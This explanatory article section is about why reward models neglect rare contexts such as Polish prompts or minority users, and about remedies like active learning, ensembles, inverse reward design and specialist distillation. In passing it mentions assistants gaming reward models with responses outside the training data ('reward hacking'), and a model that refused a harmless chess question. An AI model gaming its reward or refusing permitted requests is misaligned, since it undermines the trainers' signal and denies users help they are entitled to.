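The weights protect only what the target set measures. If Polish pairs don't help with mathematics, a STEM target does nothing to keep their weight up, and the reward model could become less accurate on Polish than before. The method accepts any target whose gradient can be computed, so a developer could use one that combines several contexts, or one that tracks whichever context the model handles worst. That would require trusted pairs from every context the developer wants to protect, so it wouldn't help with a context that nobody has noticed.

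### Collecting pairs where they are missing

Once developers know which context is short of data, the obvious step is to collect more pairs from it. In the earlier example with 200 parameters for each context, another 2,000 pairs from the rare context would halve its excess loss of 0.05. If the 2,000 new pairs instead followed the original mixture, only 40 would come from the rare context, and its excess loss would fall to just 0.049.

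Random collection is especially wasteful for very small contexts. Because only 0.4% of pairs are Polish, annotators would have to label about 25,000 random pairs to get 100 Polish ones. A language detector could pick out Polish prompts before anyone labels them. Such filtering is harder for contexts without an obvious marker, such as users with unusual tastes.

Active learning lets the model's own uncertainty decide which pairs people label. A common rule, information gain, chooses the pair whose label would reveal most about the model's parameters. It compares several plausible versions of the reward model:

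information gain = uncertainty of their averaged prediction − average uncertainty of their separate predictions

This invented example uses two versions of a model. Uncertainty is in bits, and each percentage is the probability that response A wins.

| Pair | Version 1 | Version 2 | Uncertainty of the average | Average uncertainty | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
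| Polish question | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Hindi question | 90% | 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The rule selects the Polish question because the two versions make opposite predictions about it, and skips the short story because both predict an even split among the judges. This is an advantage over methods that select examples with high loss. But the rule also skips the Hindi question if both versions make the same wrong prediction about it.

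*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested this rule on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking and twirling a pen. Each reward model could receive 60 labels for pairs from a pool of 150,000. The paper compared five ways of representing uncertainty. When a formula supplied the labels, choosing pairs by information gain did at least as well as random choice for all five, and clearly better for some. When crowd workers supplied the labels, it didn't beat random choice for any of them. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had conflicting preferences, which the reward models couldn't represent.

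Results for language models are also mixed. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection when assistants learned by DPO from newly generated responses, though it tested only one selection strategy. It attributes the result partly to how much modern models already know before preference training. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites an earlier experiment by Gleave and Irving in which using an ensemble to select data for language reward models worked no better than selecting at random. However, *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports a selection method that beat existing ones on Anthropic's preference data. Reward models trained on the data it selected picked better responses from sets of eight, as judged by two larger reward models.

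These comparisons are a poor guide to performance in rare contexts, because a random sample does well on average if most test prompts are common. If developers can identify a rare context, they can set a quota of examples for it and fill the quota at random from that context. This method doesn't rely on the model to detect its own weaknesses.

### Transfer without preference labels

A developer may have thousands of Korean conversations but no judgements of which responses are better. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses such unlabelled text to transfer preferences from a labelled source domain, such as English. Its method, DIAL, adds two small parts to a language model. The usual reward layer learns from the English preference pairs, and a critic learns to tell English from Korean from the model's internal representations of the text.

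The language model trains against the critic, so it learns representations in which the two languages look alike. It also has to keep good English answers distinguishable from bad ones. If it does both, good Korean answers should end up near good English ones, and the reward layer can score them correctly.

Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer with a two-billion-parameter model. The table averages their results within each setting. The last column gives the results for a model trained on preference labels from the target domain.

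| Source → target | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai, Chinese | Accuracy | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal → informal Reddit posts | Accuracy | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 10 labelled safety examples → full dataset | Accuracy | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Parts of essays → whole essays | Rank correlation with human scores | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

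Across languages, DIAL did as well as training on target labels. This test was favourable because the Korean, Thai and Chinese texts were machine translations of English ones and kept the original labels, so preferences couldn't differ between languages as they might between real Korean and American users. In the essay test, where the domains differed more, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method had a slightly higher rank correlation.

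DIAL can't detect a context where people want something different. In the length example, making the two contexts look alike would only strengthen the wrong preference in the rare one. Wu and Choudhury also point out that the model can match the domains incorrectly. Suppose it must find the odd one out, and the source examples show a vegetable among fruits while the target examples show a fruit among vegetables. The model could match fruits with vegetables and learn the rule "not fruit", which is right for the source and wrong for the target.

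### Penalising and deferring uncertain scores

Developers can also accept that the reward model is unreliable in some contexts and limit the harm when they use it, which requires knowing how uncertain each score is. The most common approach is an ensemble, a set of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training samples. If the models give the same response very different scores, at least some of them must be wrong.

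*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes three ways to combine scores from several reward models: take the mean, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the mean. The last two are pessimistic, meaning they give a lower reward when the models are uncertain.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
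| B | 0.5, 1.0, 3.0, 3.5, 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.35 |

B has the higher mean score, but A ranks higher under both pessimistic rules. Using either pessimistic rule keeps the assistant from learning to write responses that only some of the models score highly. But pessimism doesn't improve the ranking if the scores for all the responses to a Polish prompt are equally uncertain, because subtracting the same amount from every score leaves their order unchanged.

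Comparing scores across models also requires care, because two models can produce the same rankings but very different score levels. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, reduces this problem with a training penalty that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

*RewardUQ* gives each score a range and calls a ranking confident if the two ranges don't overlap. Suppose response A scores 1.0 and response B scores 0.2, both plus or minus 0.5. The ranges overlap between 0.5 and 0.7, so the ranking is not confident. The probability that A is preferred to B could be from 45% to 86%. A developer could leave such a pair out of training or send it to a human judge.

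If developers only leave out uncertain pairs, they avoid new damage but don't fix the neglect, because the assistant learns nothing in the rare context. Having people judge those pairs can fix it, because each judgement adds a training pair from a context that has too few. The number of judgements needed depends on how often the models are uncertain. If they are uncertain about 2% of a million comparisons, people have to judge 20,000 pairs.

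Pessimism can also backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that more cautious training on a fixed dataset does not make later training on new responses safer when the assistant earns high rewards with responses unlike those the reward model learned from.

### When all the models are wrong together

Disagreement reveals only errors that the models don't share. Suppose the errors of K models have the same typical size s, and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ. Then

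mean squared error of the averaged score = s² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

expected variance between the models' scores = s² × (1 − ρ)

The table shows the square roots of both quantities for five models with s = 1 point.

| Correlation of errors | Typical error of the averaged score | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the average is hardly more accurate than a single model, even though the models seem to agree well. Even 100 models would lower the typical error only from 0.96 to 0.95.

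*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues in which combining several reward models did not remove the errors they shared. Ensembles helped more when their members already differed before training on preferences. This is a reason to be wary of ensembles that save compute by putting several small scoring layers on top of one language model, because all the members then start from the same representation of the text.

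Those experiments concerned responses that assistants find while maximising reward, not rare prompts. Verhoeven and colleagues' study of memorisation, described earlier, is more relevant. Their models tended to misjudge unseen pairs in which people had preferred a short answer or a refusal. An ensemble of such models would often agree on the wrong response, so disagreement between models is least useful where a shortcut learned from common contexts misleads them all in the same way.

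### Inverse reward design

Another approach assumes that a reward is reliable only in the situations its designer had in mind. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Inverse Reward Design* for rewards that people write by hand. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer really wants:

probability of a true reward, given the written one ∝ prior probability of the true reward × probability that the designer would write this reward if that were the true one

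If a feature never occurs in the environment a reward was designed for, its value in the reward has no effect on behaviour there. That value therefore reveals nothing about what the designer wants, assuming that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment they are designing for.

Their main example is a robot that crosses terrain. The designer thinks of paths and grass but not lava, which is absent from the design environment. Suppose the written reward is −1 for each step on a path and 0 for each step on lava. In a new environment, the robot can take either ten steps along a path, or four steps on a path and two across lava. The path route scores −10 and the lava route −4, so a robot that takes the written reward literally would cross the lava.

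Inverse reward design leaves the value of lava as uncertain as it was at the start. If −50 points per step is plausible, the robot could lose 104 points on the lava route, so a cautious robot that compares the worst plausible outcomes goes around. It would also go around harmless sand if the designer had never thought of sand, so this protection reduces performance somewhat whenever the unfamiliar thing turns out to be safe.

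For a reward model, the same reasoning implies that English preference pairs provide little information about any preferences specific to Hindi speakers. But it is harder to apply, because a reward model has no list of features with "Hindi" or "lava" as separate items. It learns its own representation, in which a Hindi answer may resemble the training data closely enough to receive a confident score. Developers can partly address this by recording which contexts their preference data cover and sending prompts from any other context to human judges, however confident the model is.

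## Can specialist models protect rare contexts without harming common ones?

Specialist models can help neglected contexts with little or no harm to common ones, provided the final model can tell the contexts apart. In two experiments from 2026, reward models that learned from specialists did better in nearly every group than models given ordinary mixed training. But neither experiment included a context as rare as Polish in the Nvidia data, and a specialist for such a context has very little data to learn from.

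Developers can train one specialist model per group, so that no group's examples pull the parameters away from the values another group needs. They can then combine the specialists with a router or by distillation. A router keeps all the specialists and sends each prompt to the most suitable one. Distillation trains a single new model, the student, to imitate each specialist on that specialist's group. The student's updates can still conflict, because all the groups share its parameters, but its targets come from models that already judge their own group well.

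### When can every group gain?

A new model is a Pareto improvement on an old one if no group does worse and at least one does better. A model is Pareto efficient if no such improvement on it is possible, so any change that helps one group must harm another.

In the earlier length example, if the model has one parameter for length, every value between the best one for the common context A and the best one for the rare context B is Pareto efficient, because any change that helps one context harms the other. Giving the model a separate length parameter for each context is a Pareto improvement, but only if the prompts reveal the context.

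Specialists can't remove the trade-off if the prompts don't reveal which context a pair comes from. Suppose a student model imitates one specialist on pairs from context A and another on pairs from context B. Its target probability that the longer answer is preferred is 80% for A's pairs and 20% for B's. Because it can't tell the contexts apart, its best prediction is the average over the training mixture, 78.8%. Ordinary training on the same mixture produces the same prediction.

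The trade-off is also real if the model is too small to learn both rules. In other cases it is an artefact of training. The model could serve both contexts, but training ended too soon, one context supplied nearly all the tokens, or a shortcut kept the average loss low. Specialist models are most useful in these cases.

### Routed distillation in RM-OPD

The reweighting test by Su and colleagues was part of a larger experiment in distilling generative reward models. They had 74,086 preference pairs, divided almost equally among mathematics, code and safety, and two base models with seven billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from DeepSeek. For each base, they trained three specialists, one mixed model on all the pairs, and one student with their own method, RM-OPD. The method works as follows:

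1. Train a specialist for each domain with GRPO, rewarding it for correct verdicts, and then freeze it.
2. Start the student from the same base model and have it write eight critiques of each pair of responses.
3. Use the domain label to send each critique to the matching specialist.
4. For every token in the critique, subtract the logarithm of the student's probability from the logarithm of the specialist's.
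5. Make tokens with a positive difference more likely and tokens with a negative difference less likely.

Suppose the student is judging a proof and writes the word "correct", to which it gave a probability of 0.5. If the mathematics specialist gives that word a probability of 0.1, the difference in log probability is ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −1.61, so training makes the student less likely to write it at that point. In mixed training with GRPO, by contrast, every token in a critique has the same advantage, which depends on the final verdict, so training can reinforce bad reasoning when the model guesses the verdict correctly.

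RM-OPD also reweights the domains by their share of tokens, as described earlier, and gives written criteria to the specialists but not to the student. The safety criteria, for instance, count refusing a harmless request as a failure. One test question was about the best way to "destroy" an opponent in chess. The mixed model preferred a refusal, while the RM-OPD student preferred the answer with chess advice.

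The table shows average accuracy in each domain, calculated from results on 16 benchmark parts.

| Base and domain | Mixed training | RM-OPD | Specialist | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 63.9% | 70.6% | 73.7% | 68% |
| Qwen, code | 71.4% | 74.6% | 75.9% | 71% |
| Qwen, safety | 76.5% | 79.4% | 81.4% | 60% |
| DeepSeek, mathematics | 81.8% | 86.0% | 86.9% | 83% |
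| DeepSeek, code | 69.9% | 72.0% | 72.6% | 78% |
| DeepSeek, safety | 69.5% | 73.5% | 69.8% | all, and 3.7 points more |

With the Qwen base, the mixed model did worse than the specialists on 15 of the 16 parts. With both bases, it fell furthest behind in mathematics, which had the largest share of the tokens in the reweighting test, so a large share evidently doesn't protect a domain.

Over all 16 parts, RM-OPD closed 66% of the gap between the mixed model and the specialists for Qwen, and for DeepSeek it beat the specialists by about one point. It closed less of the gap on some parts. On the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, the Qwen specialist scored 62.84%, the mixed model 46.99% and RM-OPD 54.10%, which closes 45% of the gap. This part has only 183 questions, so RM-OPD's lead over the mixed model is only 13 questions. On two sets of safety questions in RMB, another benchmark, it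 closed about a quarter of the gap. On the code part of RM-Bench, it scored 0.29 points below the mixed model.

The specialists may explain only part of RM-OPD's success. On the 12 benchmark parts that Su and colleagues used for more detailed tests with DeepSeek, RM-OPD led mixed training by 3.3 points. The lead would have been 1.6 points without the written criteria and 1.3 points without the reweighting. The mixed model had neither aid, though developers could add similar ones to mixed training.

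Mixing may also explain only part of the gap. On the same 12 parts, a model trained by the mixed procedure on mathematics alone reached 83.9% in mathematics, three points below the specialist. Both had trained only on mathematics, so some other difference between the runs must account for those three points. Adding code to the mixture raised accuracy in mathematics to 84.7%, and adding safety lowered it to 81.8%. With RM-OPD, adding safety lowered it by only one point, from 87.0% to 86.0%. Distillation therefore reduced the damage from mixing, but that damage was smaller than the full gap to the specialist.

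### A distilled student can neglect a group too

Assigning every prompt to the right specialist doesn't ensure that a distilled model keeps the specialists' gains. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) distilled three specialists, covering mathematics, code and instruction following, into a language model with three billion parameters. Plain distillation recovered only 35.6% of the specialists' gains over the starting model, while mixed reinforcement learning recovered 49.3%.

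Instruction following suffered most. It supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens, because its answers averaged 409 tokens, while answers in the other domains averaged about 10,500. The specialists rarely disagreed by much. When all three scored the same token, the highest probability was more than 2.7 times the lowest only 0.62% of the time.

Gao and colleagues gave each domain an equal share of the token weight, then shifted weight towards domains where the student was still far from its specialist. They also recalculated the student's probabilities before every update. Recovery rose to 83.4%.

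| Domain | Mixed training | Plain distillation | Balanced distillation | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21.6% | 21.3% | 22.4% | 24.2% |
| Code | 18.8% | 19.3% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Instruction following | 46.5% | 43.6% | 49.6% | 51.1% |

Balanced distillation is a Pareto improvement on both mixed training and plain distillation, so the losses under those two methods were at least partly caused by how the models were trained. Of these experiments, this one also comes closest to testing a rare context, since one domain had less than 1% of the tokens. But that domain still had tens of thousands of prompts, so it wasn't short of examples.

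Mixed training sometimes comes close to distillation from specialists. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *MOPD*, using a language model with 30 billion parameters. Distillation recovered 94% of the specialists' gains, and mixed training recovered 88%.

### PAFO

Zhao and colleagues, who measured how badly reward models predict uncommon preferences, also proposed a remedy called PAFO. Its reward model receives two kinds of information about a user: a learned code for the user's ID and examples of responses the user liked before. Training has four steps:

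1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's pairs. Most of these come from the majority, so this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training a copy on a minority group's pairs to make that group's specialist.
3. Start the student as a copy of a minority specialist.
4. Train the student on everyone's pairs, using a mixture of two losses.

The mixture is

loss = α × Bradley–Terry loss + (1 − α) × distillation loss

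The distillation loss is lowest when the student and the specialist for that user's group give each response the same probability of winning. If the specialist scores the preferred response 1.39 points higher, the student's target for that response is 80%. Developers need group labels for training but not for using the finished model.

Zhao and colleagues compared PAFO with the three personalised methods described earlier and with two simpler remedies: reweighting, and regularisation that penalises differences in how the model treats users. The table leaves out VPL and GPO, which either hardly helped the minority or made things worse.

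| Method | Information about the user | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | No | 56.67% | 87.88% | 31.47% | 78.76% |
| P-RLHF | Yes | 70.33% | 89.29% | 69.67% | 78.40% |
| Regularisation | Yes | 71.33% | 90.06% | 69.13% | 78.98% |
| Reweighting | Yes | 73.33% | 90.12% | 72.73% | 76.38% |
| PAFO | Yes | 75.00% | 91.06% | 74.47% | 78.72% |

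PAFO beat plain training by 43 points for the DSP minority and by 18 points for the Personal-LLM minority, while results for the majority either improved or hardly changed. Most of this improvement comes from information about the user. P-RLHF, which had that information but no specialists, achieved 38 of the 43 points and 14 of the 18. The plain model had to give everyone the same scores, which made a trade-off between the groups unavoidable.

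P-RLHF is therefore the fairer baseline for judging the specialists. PAFO scored 4.7 to 4.8 points higher than P-RLHF for the minorities, 1.8 points higher for the Personal-LLM majority and 0.3 points higher for the DSP majority. This is a Pareto improvement on both datasets, though the 0.3-point gain is too small to distinguish from chance.

On Personal-LLM, reweighting also raised accuracy over P-RLHF for both groups, and PAFO beat reweighting for the minority by about five of 300 test pairs. On DSP, reweighting raised accuracy by three points for the minority but lowered it by two for the majority, while PAFO did slightly better for the minority without lowering accuracy for the majority.

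Zhao and colleagues tried only weights of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the comparison provides little evidence about stronger reweighting. The DSP majority has 85% of the users, so the minority would need a weight of about 5.7 to have equal influence. A higher weight might have helped the minority more, though perhaps with more harm to the majority.

Much of the neglect also remained under PAFO. For minority users, it closed only 29% of the gap between P-RLHF and the minority specialist on Personal-LLM, and 37% on DSP. Developers couldn't use a minority specialist for everyone, because its accuracy for the majority was 74.47% on Personal-LLM and 49.41% on DSP.

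The choice of specialist for each pair mattered. When the majority's model supplied all the targets, minority accuracy was 71.33% on Personal-LLM and 69.60% on DSP, about the same as with P-RLHF. When Zhao and colleagues replaced distillation with further training on the original labels, minority accuracy was 73.67% and 67.40%. Most of the gain on Personal-LLM therefore came from starting with the minority specialist, while the gain on DSP depended on distillation.

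Zhao and colleagues also argue mathematically that distillation moves the student in a direction that helps every group. They assume that the specialist always gives the user's actual choice at least as high a probability as the student does. This assumption will often be false for a specialist trained on few pairs.

### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts reward model has several experts and a router, all trained together. Developers don't have to define the groups, because the experts can specialise by themselves. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) describes a version in which each expert has its own Bradley–Terry model and the router's weights depend on the prompt.

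Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, used this design for simulated robots. Annotators compared short recordings of a robot's movements, and the reward model scored each recording with four experts:

score = g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + g₃s₃ + g₄s₄

Each s is an expert's score, and each g is the weight the router gives that expert. The weights are never negative and sum to one. If the experts score a recording 2, 0, 1 and −1 and the weights are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the final score is 1.4. The experts share the layers that process the robot's positions and actions over time, so each expert can learn from the whole dataset.

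Without a further rule, the router soon gave nearly all the weight to one expert, so Yuan and colleagues added a small penalty for using the experts unequally on average. The penalty is weak enough to allow an expert for a context with a 2% share. Reserving one of four experts for that context would add only about 0.0007 to the loss, while serving context B properly in the length example would lower the mean loss by 0.017.

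Yuan and colleagues tested the reward models by training robots on the models' scores and measuring how well the robots did their tasks. On six walking and running tasks with labels from 100 annotators, the average task score was 84.3 with a four-expert reward model and 77.4 with an otherwise identical model that had one expert. Going from one expert to two accounted for 4.2 points of that 6.9-point gain.

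They then varied the number of annotators while keeping the number of pairs the same. With ten annotators, the two models did about equally well. As the number rose to 100, the single-expert model got worse and the mixture hardly changed. The mixture also had little advantage on five manipulation tasks with ten annotators, averaging 74.6% against the single-expert model's 73.4%. It was six points worse on opening a door, a task that annotators seem to judge by the same standard.

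These results suggest that a mixture helps when annotators use different criteria, but they don't show that it protects a minority of annotators. Yuan and colleagues measured how well the robots did the tasks, not how accurate the reward model was for each kind of annotator. The router also has information about the recording but not about the annotator, so if two annotators disagree about the same pair, the model can give only one ranking.

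The mixture's greater resistance to wrong labels could explain part of the gain. When the researchers flipped another 30% of the labels, the mixture kept 88% of its original score, while the single-expert model kept 74%.

### What specialists cost

A specialist for a rare context has to learn from few examples. In *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024) trained separate reward models on five datasets and a router to choose between them. This setup averaged 70.03% accuracy, compared with 69.48% for a single model trained on all the data. The improvement came almost entirely from two of the larger datasets. On the smallest dataset (6,176 pairs, 4.4% of the data), the specialist reached 72.99% and the single model 73.11%. The margin of error is about three points, so either model could be slightly better there.

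This is a problem for a context like Polish, which has 180 pairs. Developers can start the specialist from a model trained on everyone's preferences, as in PAFO, or let specialists share features, which helped small groups in some of the experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues. But if the specialist isn't clearly better than the mixed model, imitating it will do little to improve the student.

A weak specialist may still be useful if the student doesn't copy it completely. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), the student also learns from its own rewards, and the specialist only helps determine which part of each update to strengthen. On four reasoning tasks, the student averaged 58.8, compared with 44.7 for the specialists and 47.7 for mixed training. All four tasks had equal shares, so the method remains untested with specialists that are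 weak for lack of data.

Specialists also need more computing power or memory. With three domains, RM-OPD requires four training runs instead of one, although each specialist trains on only a third of the data. After distillation, only one model has to be run, whereas a router needs all the specialists. Namgoong and colleagues' router system had six times as many parameters as the single model. They reduced it to almost the single model's size by sharing one language model and storing only a small set of changes for each specialist. This smaller version had an average accuracy of 69.75%.

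Developers can avoid distillation by combining the specialists' parameters directly. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, averaging the parameters recovered only 33% of the specialists' gains. Adding all the specialists' parameter changes to the shared starting model recovered 86%, but the gains were less even across domains than with distillation.

Routing errors can reduce accuracy for common groups. Suppose a router is meant to send the majority of DSP users to P-RLHF and the minority to their specialist model, but sends 10% of each group to the wrong one. The specialist ranks 82.73% of minority users' pairs correctly, so the minority's accuracy would be 0.9 × 82.73% + 0.1 × 69.67% = 81.4%, nearly 12 points higher than with P-RLHF alone. The majority's accuracy would be 0.9 × 78.40% + 0.1 × 49.41% = 75.5%, a loss of almost three points, so the result would no longer be a Pareto improvement.

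Most of these methods also need group labels during training, and a single label can be too crude. A request for a Python program that checks a proof belongs to both code and mathematics. *MOPD-Router* (2026) weights the specialists at each token instead of relying on labels. A specialist gets weight if the change it would make to the student's prediction points in the same direction as what it learned in its own training. With three language-model specialists, this scored 3.95 points higher on average than assigning each prompt to a specialist by its label. Developers still need separate training data for each specialist, so they must already know which contexts to protect.

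A context outside every group has no specialist. A router with specialists only for Polish and Chinese would have to send a Hindi question to one of them, unless developers also kept a general model for prompts that fit no group. Su and colleagues tested their DeepSeek student on ordinary chat, which wasn't one of its three domains. Its accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 58.1% for the mixed model and 59.4% for the base model before training. On creative writing, it scored 5.3 points higher than the mixed model on one test and 2.8 points lower on another.
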